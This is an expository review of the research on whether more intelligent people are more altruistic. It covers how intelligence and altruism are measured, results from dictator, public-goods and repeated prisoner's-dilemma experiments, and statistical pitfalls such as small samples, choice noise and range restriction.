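# Are more intelligent people more altruistic? The evidence on cognitive ability and concern for others

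## What counts as intelligence and what counts as altruism

Psychologists and economists study the relationship between intelligence and altruism by testing people's reasoning, vocabulary or numerical ability, then observing how much they give away or how often they help, or asking how much they care about others. If people with higher scores tend to be more generous, the two traits are positively correlated. Philosophers are also interested in the answer, because some of them hold that good reasoning by itself pushes any intelligent agent, human or not, towards impartial concern.

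The experimental evidence is fairly recent. When Chen, Chiu and colleagues wrote *Too smart to be selfish* (2012), they knew of only a few earlier experiments that had paired an ability test with a measure of generosity, and the results conflicted on whether the link was positive or negative. They ran their own experiment with students at Rutgers University in the United States. Among the 86 students with full records, those with higher scores on the maths part of a college entrance exam tended to give more to another student, while those with higher college grades tended to give less. Researchers treat both exam scores and grades as measures of intelligence, so the link they find with generosity can depend a good deal on which one they use.

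### Intelligence and its stand-ins

Psychologists use "intelligence" for a very broad capacity to reason, plan, solve problems, grasp abstract ideas and learn from experience. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) repeats a similar, much-cited definition and lists "cognitive ability" as a near-synonym. In practice, both terms refer to how well a person does on tests of reasoning, vocabulary, number and memory.

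Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one such mental test tend to do well on the others, however different the tasks look. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century and found the same pattern in all of them, with a single common factor accounting for around 40% of the differences between people. Psychologists call that factor general intelligence, or *g*. Nobody yet knows what produces it, but Deary and colleagues point out that it does not depend much on the choice of tests, since two different batteries put people in nearly the same order. It is also stable, with scores at age 11 correlating at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80.

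The best measure of general intelligence is therefore a battery of varied tests, and a full IQ test comes close to that. A full test is seldom practical in studies of altruism. Many use a single test that tracks the common factor well, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a geometric pattern. Others use existing scores. Where military service is compulsory, the armed forces test most young men of a given age on several kinds of problem, which makes conscription scores a good measure. However, these scores leave out most women, and conscripts who want to avoid service have little reason to try hard.

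American studies often measure intelligence with the SAT, the college entrance exam used in the Rutgers experiment. *Scholastic Assessment or g* (Frey and Detterman, 2004) found a correlation of 0.82 between the SAT scores of 917 people and a general factor extracted from the US armed services' test battery. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* (Frey, 2019) reports later estimates from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the sample and the definition of intelligence. Test anxiety also affects SAT scores somewhat. The SAT has one clear advantage over a laboratory test, because the people who take it care about the result. An unpaid test partly measures willingness to make an effort for nothing, which could itself be connected with generosity. Grades are worse than SAT scores in this respect, because they also reflect self-discipline and patience.

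Large surveys usually use a vocabulary test, since an interviewer can get through ten words in a couple of minutes. Scores correlate well with the general factor for such a short test, but they also reflect schooling and the language a person grew up with. Vocabulary also holds roughly steady into later life, while reasoning and memory decline, so a survey of retired people could find that giving is linked to vocabulary but not to reasoning.

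Psychologists disagree about whether the cognitive reflection test measures anything besides ability. The test consists of short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say at once that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled many earlier studies and found that general intelligence and numerical ability together explained 69% of the variation in scores. They found no sign of a separate factor for reflection.

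*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. Researchers from both sides of the dispute gave 4,407 people online eight reflection puzzles and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. The two scores correlated at 0.75, or 0.88 after a correction for measurement error. Yet puzzle scores predicted patience, attitudes to risk and beliefs about religion and the paranormal better than maths scores did. When the researchers told people which answers were wrong and let them try again, the puzzle scores behaved more like scores on a maths test. The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest, since a correlation of 0.88 means that the two tests share about 77% of their variation. The remaining variation still matters for altruism. If people who solve the bat-and-ball puzzle give more to charity,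 it may be because they stop to think before deciding, which a very able person can fail to do.

The weakest measure of intelligence is self-rated ability, such as survey answers about how good people think they are at maths. These answers reflect confidence as well as skill. People who rate their own maths highly may also rate their own kindness highly, in which case a correlation between the two ratings reflects self-regard more than either trait.

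### Four things that go by the name of altruism

Altruism is less well defined than intelligence. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021) found 273 articles on prosocial behaviour or altruism published in four leading psychology journals since 2010, of which only 70 included a definition. Prosocial behaviour, the broader term, usually covers any act that benefits others, whatever the motive. Altruism is narrower, and studies use the word for at least four things.

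Some researchers define altruism by its motive. The psychologist Daniel Batson defines it as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare. An employee who flatters the boss to win a promotion intends to please the boss, but the ultimate goal is the promotion, so the act is prosocial but not altruistic. *Consumption replaces charity*, a paper on shopping as a form of poverty relief in China, quotes a passage in which Batson and his co-authors list four ultimate goals that can lead someone to help: benefiting oneself, benefiting another individual, benefiting a group, or upholding a moral principle. They count only the second as altruism. Under this definition, someone who sends money abroad purely because she has concluded that it is right is not acting altruistically. This is a difficulty for the hypothesis that intelligence makes people more altruistic through moral reasoning.

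Economists mostly use "altruism" to mean an act that leaves the giver with less money, time or energy and somebody else with more. Motive is not part of this definition, so an observer can just count what changed hands. (Biologists also define altruism by what the giver loses, but they measure the loss in surviving offspring over a lifetime, which no laboratory game can capture.) Altruism in the strict sense adds a condition about motive, since the giver must be willing to bear the loss for another's good with no expectation of return.

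Other studies ask people how important it is to them to help others, or how often they have done so. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a scale of 21 such items with 759 Chinese students, including items on listening to friends' complaints and supporting family members who feel down. Answers correlated at 0.29 with scores on Raven's matrices. That is a respectable correlation, but listening to a friend requires little sacrifice and friends tend to return the favour, and the study relied entirely on the students' own reports.

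The last meaning is affective empathy, which is feeling with, or concern for, someone who suffers. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and it doesn't require concern for them; a successful swindler needs it too. Questionnaires often add the two together. Guo and colleagues, for example, used the total score of a scale that covers taking another's perspective, absorption in fictional characters, concern for people in need, and distress at the sight of suffering. If more intelligent people have a higher total, the difference could come entirely from the parts about understanding.

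Pfattheicher and colleagues warn that a finding about one kind of giving may not apply to another. A person can also feel strong concern for others without giving anything, or give regularly out of duty while feeling little concern.

### The games

Much of the evidence on costly acts comes from games that economists run with small sums of money. In the simplest, the dictator game, one person receives a sum, such as $10, and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep it all. In the standard version that Chen and colleagues ran, students kept $6.11 on average and gave away $3.89. Other students played a version in which every dollar they gave up became three dollars for the other person, and they kept more, $7.18.

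In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. With typical payoffs the outcomes look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $6 each | You get $0, the other gets $10 |
| You defect | You get $10, the other gets $0 | $3 each |

Defecting earns you more whatever the other player does. You get $10 instead of $6 if they cooperate, and $3 instead of nothing if they defect. But two defectors each earn half of what two cooperators would. In a one-shot game, where the players never meet again, cooperating therefore costs you money. In a repeated game, it can earn you more. Suppose the other player cooperates until you first defect, then always defects. Defecting now gains you $4 once but loses you $3 in every later round, so a wholly selfish player does better to cooperate if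 two or more rounds are still to come. Cooperation in a repeated game can therefore result from good planning alone, without any concern for the other player.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four people receive $10 each and put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and 50 cents to each of the other three. If everyone puts in everything, each person ends up with $20. If three people put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the three get $15 each and the fourth gets $25.

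Social value orientation is a score based on a series of small choices that split money or points between oneself and another person. In one of the nine items that Chen and colleagues used, a student could take 540 points and leave the other person 280, take 480 and leave 480, or take 480 and leave 80. Psychologists call the first choice individualistic, because it brings the chooser the most. The equal split is prosocial, and the last choice is competitive, because the chooser gives up 60 points to finish further ahead of the other person. About 40% of the students mostly made prosocial choices, another 40% mostly individualistic ones, and 5% mostly competitive ones; the rest followed no clear pattern. The stakes were tiny, since 60 points were worth a little over one cent. Because the prosocial option was an equal split in all nine items, a student who likes equal numbers would get the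 same score as one who cares about the other person.

The same students played the dictator game, another accepted measure of generosity. Those who made more prosocial choices tended to give away a larger share of the money, but the correlation was only about 0.48.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a person's ability doesn't help you predict their altruism, while at 1 you could predict it exactly. To interpret the values in between, you also need the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

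Take a correlation of 0.15 between ability and altruism, and suppose that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The share of people above the median in ability who are also above the median in altruism is then

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π = 0.5 + 0.048 ≈ 55%.

With a correlation of *r* = 0.15, among 1,000 people, about 274 of the 500 above the median in ability would also be above the median in altruism, compared with 250 if there were no link. Ability accounts for *r*², or a little over 2%, of the variation in altruism. A person one standard deviation higher in ability will on average be 0.15 standard deviations higher in altruism. In the standard dictator game at Rutgers, where the standard deviation was $2.66, that person would give about 40 cents more on average.

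A correlation of this size is nearly useless for predicting how generous a particular intelligent person is, but it can still matter across a population. Deary and colleagues report that childhood test scores correlate with the risk of death at only about 0.15 to 0.2, which corresponds to a 20–25% lower risk for each additional 15 IQ points.

Small studies can easily miss a weak correlation or find one that doesn't exist. A study needs roughly 350 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. With 86 people, chance can shift the estimate by about 0.2 in either direction, enough to turn a weak positive link into a negative one. Crude measures also make correlations look weaker. A single decision about $10 is a noisy measure of how altruistic someone is, so the true link may be stronger than the observed one.

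### Why there might be a link, and what it must survive

Guo and colleagues collect several reasons to expect intelligent people to be more prosocial. They may be better at seeing what others need and how to help. They may look further ahead and see that a good reputation will benefit them, or use generosity to signal their own quality. Giving is also a smaller sacrifice for people who earn money easily. Philosophers such as Peter Singer add that a person who reasons well may come to see that her own interests matter no more than anyone else's. But an intelligent person may also see more quickly that selfishness would earn her more in a dictator game or a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

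Most of these would produce a correlation even if more intelligent people were no more concerned for others, and so would several incidental effects of upbringing and measurement. Researchers therefore need to check the link in several ways before concluding that intelligence makes people more altruistic.

1. It should appear with more than one good measure of ability, and in samples large enough to detect it.
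2. It should hold when nothing can come back to the giver, as in an anonymous, one-shot game.
3. Real money, time or votes should show it, and not questionnaires alone.
4. It should survive a comparison within families. Educated parents may raise children who both test well and give, which makes upbringing a confounder, a third factor that creates a link between the other two. Comparing twins with each other removes whatever the twins share.
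5. It should remain among people of equal wealth. Adult income is often a mediator, a step on the path by which ability leads to giving: a clever person earns more and so donates more. Ability then does increase donations, but the donor need not care more than a poorer neighbour does.
6. Able people should show more concern for others, and not only more skill at reading them.
7. The concern should reach beyond friends and family to strangers, foreigners and perhaps animals. Psychologists call the set of beings whose welfare a person counts the moral circle.
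8. If ability or careful thinking is really the cause, then a change in it should change how much people give.

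## Testing whether able people give more when nothing comes back

An anonymous, one-shot dictator game is the cleanest test of concern for others, because the recipient can't reward or punish the giver. Researchers have paired such games with ability tests since at least 2002.

### Results in both directions

In 2007 Millet and Dewitte reported that people who scored higher on Raven's matrices had a stronger preference for altruistic splits. Their experiment added a fourth option to the usual social value orientation choices. It gave the chooser the same amount as the equal split but gave the other person more. Chen and colleagues point out that the money was hypothetical and that ability was linked only to this fourth option, not to the equal split. The higher scorers therefore favoured a gift that cost them no more than the equal split.

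The Rutgers experiment used real money, although only one student in four received it. Each student gave to a second student and received from a third, so nobody could return a favour. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the maths SAT kept an estimated 70 cents to $1.10 less of the $10. Verbal scores had no clear link with giving. Among the 86 students with SAT records, those with a grade average one point higher, such as an A rather than a B, kept about $1.50 more. But among the 185 students with grade records, the estimate fell to 56 cents, which could easily be chance.

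Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast between maths scores and grades to motivation, which they think affects grades more than SAT results. If they are right, ability itself is associated with generosity, and the negative results come from tests that also measure effort. But the link faded when the sample doubled, so it may not need an explanation.

The strongest positive result comes from *Smart or Selfish* (Lohse 2014), in which Heidelberg students played a single public goods game in groups of four. Each player had €4, and each euro contributed returned 50 cents to every member of the group. Among the 108 students in the standard version, those who solved none of the three cognitive reflection puzzles contributed 44% of their money on average, while those who solved all three contributed 73%. The correlation between score and contribution was 0.34, which is large for this field. Almost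 all of the difference came from people who contributed everything, who made up 15% of the lowest scorers and 50% of the highest. The share who contributed nothing hardly varied with score. Lohse paid students for correct answers, so differences in effort should have affected scores less than in an unpaid test.

In other experiments, by contrast, abler people tended to give or cooperate less. Chen and colleagues report that in a 2002 experiment by Brandstätter and Güth, test scores correlated at −0.29 with giving in a dictator game. The abler players also expected other dictators to give less, so they may have been following what they took to be normal behaviour. Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman found in 2004 that dictators with higher scores on the Wonderlic, a short general ability test, gave slightly less, though the link was weak overall and not statistically significant among men. Lohse cites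 a 2013 experiment in which Kanazawa and Fontaine reported that more intelligent people defected more often in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He also cites a 2014 experiment in which Nielsen, Tyran and Wengström found that strict free-riders in a public goods game had higher reflection scores than people who cooperated.

Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro found little sign that more able people give either more or less. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, cite the published 2013 paper as evidence that school test scores don't affect giving in a dictator game. Chen and colleagues, citing a 2012 version, describe a weak link between cognitive ability and selfishness.

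Nearly all these players were students. Ogawa, Kawamura and Matsushita (2018), in *The Higher the Cognitive ability of, and/or the Younger, the Dictator*, recruited about 520 Japanese adults aged 20 to 85. Half were recipients, so the results come from 259 dictators, who each divided 2,000 yen (about $18) and then spent ten minutes on 16 of Raven's matrices. The researchers conclude that more able people are more selfish, but their evidence is weak. The plain correlation between score and gift was −0.06. In their first model, each extra correct answer reduced the gift by 17 yen, less than 1% of the money. But older people gave more and scored lower, and when the researchers compared people of the same age, the estimate shrank to 4 yen, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 yen. The negative effect returned only after they added separate terms for very high and very low scorers,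 and the term for high scorers was positive.

Kawamura and Ogawa (2018), in *The effect of cognitive ability and ageing on sender behavior*, reanalysed data from the 208 dictators in Osaka. They calculated that a person with 12 correct answers gave almost the same amount as a person with one. They also compared the dictators with 117 people who had played an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. Each extra correct answer was associated with giving about 22 yen less in the dictator game and offering about 19 yen more in the ultimatum game. Both estimates are weak, but they are consistent with able players working out when a generous offer is in their own interest. In an experiment that lets the recipient respond, able people could therefore appear generous when they are only protecting their own earnings.

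| Researchers | Measure of ability | Decision | People who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millet and Dewitte | Raven's matrices | Hypothetical splits | Preferred to give more, at no cost beyond an equal split |
| Chen and colleagues | Maths SAT | $10 dictator game, 86 students | Gave more |
| Chen and colleagues | College grades | $10 dictator game, 185 students | Gave less, but not clearly |
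| Lohse | Reflection test | €4 public goods game, 108 students | Gave much more |
| Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro | School tests | Dictator game | Gave about the same |
| Brandstätter and Güth | Cognitive tests | Dictator game | Gave less |
| Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman | Wonderlic | Dictator game | Gave slightly less |
| Kanazawa and Fontaine | Intelligence | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated less |
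| Nielsen, Tyran and Wengström | Reflection test | Public goods game | Were more often free-riders |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Raven's matrices | 2,000-yen dictator game, 259 adults | Gave about the same as others of their age |

Given the size of Lohse's sample, the true correlation in his game probably lies between 0.16 and 0.50, while for the Japanese dictators it probably lies between −0.18 and 0.06. These ranges don't overlap, so chance can't easily explain all the disagreement, and the games, the tests or the players must differ in some way that matters. One obvious difference is the price of giving. A Japanese dictator paid one yen for every yen the recipient gained, whereas a student in Heidelberg who contributed a euro lost only 50 cents and earned the other three players €1.50 in total.

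### What reflective people will pay for

Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara directly varied how much giving cost the dictator. They analysed 24 decisions by each of 98 people, whom they sorted by their answers to the three reflection puzzles. About 40% were "reflective", with at least two right answers, and about half were "impulsive", with at least two of the obvious wrong ones. Reflective dictators were more selfish than the others when they could increase their own earnings, but gave significantly more when their own payment was fixed and they chose only the recipient's. Impulsive dictators tended to even out the two payments, particularly when that cost them money.

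A gift in a standard dictator game can therefore come from a wish to help or from a liking for equal shares. A player who gives nothing may be indifferent to the recipient or may want to finish ahead. To separate these motives, Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, gave 150 students at Chapman University in the United States four choices. In each, the student could choose $2 for both people or an unequal option. The table shows what a person with each motive would choose.

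| Unequal option | Altruist | Egalitarian | Spiteful person | Selfish person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 for you, $1 for the other | Equal | Equal | Unequal | Either |
| $3 for you, $1 for the other | Equal | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| $2 for you, $4 for the other | Unequal | Equal | Equal | Either |
| $3 for you, $5 for the other | Unequal | Equal | Equal | Unequal |

None of the choices identifies a motive by itself, but the pattern across all four does. The researchers summarise each pattern with two numbers. If *x* is your own payment and *y* the other person's, the value you place on a split is

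*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here α measures how much you mind being behind, which the researchers call envy, and β measures how much you mind being ahead, which they call compassion. Suppose you can split money equally, with $2 each, or keep your $2 and let the other person have $4. The equal split is worth 2 to you and the unequal one 2 − 2α, so you refuse the unequal split only if α is above zero. If the alternative is instead $3 for you and $1 for the other person, it is worth 3 − 2β, so you turn down the extra dollar only if β is above 0.5. An altruist in this model has a negative α, because she is pleased when the other person is ahead.

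Reflective students differed most from the others when giving cost them nothing. Nearly 80% of those with above-average reflection scores let the other person have $4, compared with about 42% of the rest. The more reflective students were also less likely to cut the other person's payment to $1 for no gain. The predicted share who did so was roughly 24% among students who solved none of seven puzzles and 4% among those who solved all seven. But more reflective students were no more willing to give up a dollar of their own so the other person would get $2 instead of $1.

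Corgnet and colleagues repeated the experiment with 158 students in Madrid, using larger sums and two extra choices. Again, reflective students were more likely to make a gift that cost them nothing: 68% did so, compared with 48% of the others. One of the new choices let a student give up €2 of an equal €10 split so that the other person gained €6. About 15% of the reflective students and about 16% of the others did this. In both countries, reflective students were less spiteful and less attached to equality, but showed no sign of being more willing to give up money to help.

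If impulsive people give away half because they like equal shares, they will give more than reflective people in a standard dictator game even when both groups care equally about the recipient. The negative results may therefore not show a difference in concern for others. The €2 gift in Madrid and a contribution in Lohse's Heidelberg game both cost the giver 50 cents for every €1.50 that others gained, so price does not explain the different result in Heidelberg. A possible reason is that contributors in Heidelberg could hope the others would contribute too, so that nobody would fall behind. Reflective students may have expected their partners to contribute more without caring more about them.

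It is also unclear whether these results reflect intelligence or the habit of stopping to think. The American students also took a short version of Raven's matrices. On their own, those scores predicted the same generous choices, though less strongly, and the link disappeared once the researchers took reflection scores into account. Corgnet and colleagues infer that general intelligence doesn't explain the effect. However, their students all did fairly well on the matrices, averaging 14.6 out of 18 with nobody below 8, while scores on the reflection puzzles were more spread out. A test with more widely spread scores will usually be the stronger predictor in such a comparison, even if both tests measure the same ability.

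### Generosity as a signal of intelligence

Millet and Dewitte theorized that able people might be generous because giving is a costly signal of intelligence. Such a signal is credible only if people who lack the trait find it too expensive to fake. Suppose a reputation for cleverness is worth *b* to anyone who has it. A gift costs a clever person *c* and a less clever person a larger amount, *C*, because the clever person can earn the money back more easily. If *b* is more than *c* but less than *C*, only clever people gain by giving, so anyone who sees the gift can infer that the giver is clever.

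Nobody can draw that inference from an anonymous gift. The recipient doesn't know who gave it and the giver's friends never hear of it, so *b* is zero and under the theory an able person has no reason to give. Millet and Dewitte's own evidence doesn't help much either, since the option that able people preferred cost them no more than an equal split.

A defender of the theory could answer that people bring their everyday habits into the laboratory. Someone who has learned that generosity earns admiration may go on being generous when nobody is watching. There is some evidence that habits carry over in this way. Ogawa and colleagues ran part of their experiment in Nishikawa, a mountain town of about 5,000 people, where dictators gave away 46% of their money, compared with 30% in Osaka. A town official told them that residents have to clear snow and look after irrigation channels together,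 and so tend to share things equally. (The researchers also recruited differently in the two places, and in Nishikawa the anonymous recipient was someone who lived or worked in the same small town.)

But habit is a poor explanation of why *reflective* people would give. Corgnet and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peysakhovich and Rand first had people play repeated games, where cooperation was profitable for some players but not others. Everyone then played one-shot games. Those who had got used to profitable cooperation were more generous to their new partners, but only if they had low reflection scores. High scorers seem to have noticed that the situation had changed. If signalling does make able people generous, it should do so mainly when others are watching, and a public gift made for that reason would be weak evidence of concern for the recipient.

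Lohse suggests another explanation that doesn't depend on an audience. Able students can expect to earn more later, so they may feel they can afford to give away a few euros.

### Mistakes that look like gifts

Players in these games sometimes give money away by mistake. A wholly selfish player might mean to keep all $10 but, in a fifth of decisions, give away a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 picked at random. The random amounts average $5, so this player gives away $1 per decision on average, or 10% of the $10. An equally selfish but more careful player who makes this mistake in only one of 20 decisions gives away 25 cents on average. If the careful player also does better on ability tests, a researcher would find that able people give less, even though the two players are equally selfish.

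More generally, if someone intends to give a share *g* and picks at random in a proportion *e* of decisions, the average gift is

(1 − *e*)*g* + *e*/2.

Mistakes therefore increase giving whenever the intended share is less than half. It usually is, since the average gift in dictator games was 28% in a review that Ogawa and colleagues cite. If less able people make more mistakes, a dictator game will make them look more generous than they are. Even a small bias could matter. In the first Japanese model, before the adjustment for age, a person one standard deviation higher on the matrices gave about 3% less of the pie. Among selfish players, a difference of six percentage points in the rate of random choices would be enough to produce that gap.

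Lohse measured mistakes by having another 64 students play his public goods game with three computer partners. The computers' contributions were set in advance and no one received their earnings, so students who contributed lost money without benefiting anyone. Half of the students contributed anyway, and the average contribution was 26%. Students who had solved none of the puzzles contributed 36% to the computers, which is not significantly different from the 44% that similar students contributed to people. The highest scorers contributed about 25% to computers and 73% to people. Much of the low scorers' apparent generosity may therefore have been confusion, and the true link between reflection and cooperation in this game could be stronger than 0.34. Lohse also asked all his students afterwards which contribution would have earned them the most. Only 55% knew that it was zero, and among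 them the link was slightly stronger.

A single decision can't show whether a person meant what she chose, so Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, asked 300 students in Mainz to make 240 choices each. Every choice was between a sum of money for the student and another, usually larger, sum for someone else. Each pair of sums came up five times, and a student who answered the same question differently must have been partly guessing.

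In Witzig's model, β is the weight that a person puts on the other's money and 1 − β the weight on her own (this β is not the same as Corgnet and colleagues' measure of compassion). Without any mistakes, she takes the money for herself whenever the ratio of her sum to the other person's is greater than β/(1 − β). With mistakes, the probability that she takes it is, in simplified form,

Φ[(ln(self/other) − ln(β/(1 − β))) / ν],

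where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ν is the amount of noise in her judgement. Altruism determines the ratio at which she switches from one option to the other, and noise determines how sharply she switches. On average the students were indifferent when their own sum was 47% of the other person's, so they would give up about €4.70 for someone else to receive €10.

Half of the students had to add up the amounts, seeing €3.52 + €1.14, for example, where the others saw €4.66. Their choices responded less to the size of the payments, as the model predicts when noise increases. They were also slightly more generous, taking the money for themselves 42.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for students who saw plain amounts. Witzig tested whether adding had made them kinder by using a task in which kindness could play no part. The students saw the same numbers again, labelled A and B,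 and had to say whether A was bigger than half of B. Those who saw plain numbers were right 97% of the time and those who saw sums 92%. Students who had to add chose A less often, just as they had taken the money less often. Nobody gains when a student wrongly picks B, so the apparent extra altruism was probably a misjudgement of the amounts.

Students who did better on the reflection and numeracy tests made less noisy choices. In a study with only one decision per person, a link between ability and giving may therefore partly reflect more accurate choices by abler people. Repeated choices alone didn't fully solve this problem, because several versions of Witzig's model fitted the altruism data almost equally well. He could tell them apart only after adding the number task, which has right answers.

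### Small groups of similar students

Many of the conflicting findings come from samples too small to support them. Brandstätter and Güth reported a correlation of −0.29 at a significance level that implies roughly 50 players, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.53 to −0.01. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara had only about 40 reflective people.

University students also vary less in ability than the general population, which makes any link between ability and giving harder to detect. Suppose the correlation is 0.15 in the whole population, and ability scores at a university are only 60% as spread out. The correlation among its students would be about 0.09, and a researcher would need around 950 of them to have a good chance of detecting it, compared with 350 people from the general population. The reflection test makes this worse among strong students because it can't distinguish between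 those who solve all three puzzles, as 35% did in Heidelberg.

Scores varied widely in the Japanese sample, so a narrow range can't explain the weak link there. But because participants were aged 20 to 85, their scores partly reflected age (the two correlated at −0.55).

Selection can also distort results by weakening the usual links between different abilities. People who are good at maths are usually good with words as well, but among the 86 Rutgers students the correlation between maths and verbal SAT scores was −0.05. This can happen when a college takes students with similar total scores, because those who are weaker in one subject must then be stronger in the other. Grades were barely related to either score. Since the three measures that Chen and colleagues used had almost nothing in common in this group, it isn't surprising that they produced three different results for generosity,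 and we can't learn much about general intelligence from any of them.

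## Separating concern for others from cooperation that pays

Several of the best-known findings that intelligent people cooperate more come from repeated games, in which a selfish player who plans ahead may cooperate as readily as a kind one.

### When a selfish player cooperates

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player receives *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect, while a player who betrays a cooperator receives *T*. After each round there is a chance δ of another round with the same partner. Your partner cooperates until you defect once, then defects for good.

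If you always cooperate, you earn *R* in every round, and your expected total is

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

If you defect now, you earn *T* once. From then on your partner defects, so the best you can do is defect too and earn *P* each time. Your expected total is

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which rearranges to

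δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the chance of another round must be at least 2/4, or one half. In the earlier example with payoffs of $10, $6 and $3, it must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. Neither calculation includes the partner's earnings.

Cooperation also depends on patience. If you value a dollar in the next round at *d* dollars today, *d* × δ has to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one half and δ, the chance of meeting again, is 60%. Of two completely selfish people, one who values the later dollar at 90 cents will cooperate (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), while one who values it at 80 cents will defect (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company and found that those who did better on Raven's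 matrices were more willing to wait for a larger payment. More able people could therefore cooperate more in everyday life simply because they are more patient.

### Universities with higher test scores

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. Jones argues that more intelligent groups cooperate more because they are more patient and perceptive, qualities that the political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended for making cooperation work.

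The comparison is between universities, which differ in many ways besides test scores, and it doesn't show that higher-scoring students within each university cooperated more. A group's average ability can predict cooperation even when individual ability doesn't. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, an experimental paper on the prisoner's dilemma, describes a ten-round game in which Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that the two players' average ability predicted cooperation but a player's own ability did not. If more able people were simply kinder, each player's own score should have predicted cooperation, regardless of the partner.

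### Students sorted by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the effect of group ability directly. They gave students at the University of Warwick in England an intelligence test, then invited them back two days later to play in separate groups of higher and lower scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were chosen, and only one or two of the roughly 100 participants they asked afterwards guessed.

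In the main experiment, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. When a game ended, each student started a new one with a different partner from the same group, for up to 45 minutes in total.

The higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates in the first five games, but by the end the higher scorers were cooperating in 80–90% of rounds and the lower scorers in about 40%. This gap is hard to attribute to a difference in concern for others, which should have been visible from the start. The students' own accounts don't suggest such a difference either, since the two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

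The researchers also grouped other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated more from the first round, by about 10 percentage points, but most of the difference had disappeared by the end. Agreeableness seems to affect how people treat a stranger at first, while cognitive ability affects what they learn from experience.

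Proto and colleagues then lowered the chance of another round to 50%. Cooperation was now low in most groups of either kind, although it rose in one of the four groups of higher scorers. By the formula, a selfish player can earn more by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 8%, a condition both versions met. But the formula assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. A real partner may defect from the start, and then your first cooperative move earns 12 points instead of 25. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is worth that risk if you think at least 16% of the others will cooperate for as long as you do and the rest will always defect. With a 50% chance, you need to think at least 38% will cooperate in this way.

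The table shows the researchers' estimates of which strategies students used in their last five games, based on the students' moves. "Conditional" covers any strategy that starts by cooperating but responds to defection. The last two columns give the average points per round a player could expect from each strategy in that group.

| Chance of another round | Group | Always defect | Conditional | Always cooperate | Points from always defecting | Points from a conditional strategy |
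|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Higher scorers | 4% | 87% | 9% | 32.7 | 46.9 |
| 75% | Lower scorers | 44% | 53% | 3% | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| 50% | Higher scorers | 60% | 40% | 0% | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| 50% | Lower scorers | 77% | 23% | 0% | 27.9 | 25.2 |

The higher scorers cooperated when it paid well and mostly stopped when it didn't. In the second row, by contrast, 44% of the lower scorers always defected even though this cost them about 7 points a round. A selfish person who understood the game would have cooperated in that group, so the defectors can't have been acting on well-judged self-interest, and their behaviour is poor evidence that they cared less about their partners. (Higher scorers also decided faster and so played more games. At equal experience the gap in conditional strategies was smaller, at 74% against 50%.)

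### Small errors and neglected goals

Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to errors in carrying out a plan. When two players have just cooperated, defecting earns 2 extra points immediately but risks losing 23 points in every later round. Students defected after about 2.5% of the rounds in which both had cooperated, and those with lower test scores did so more often.

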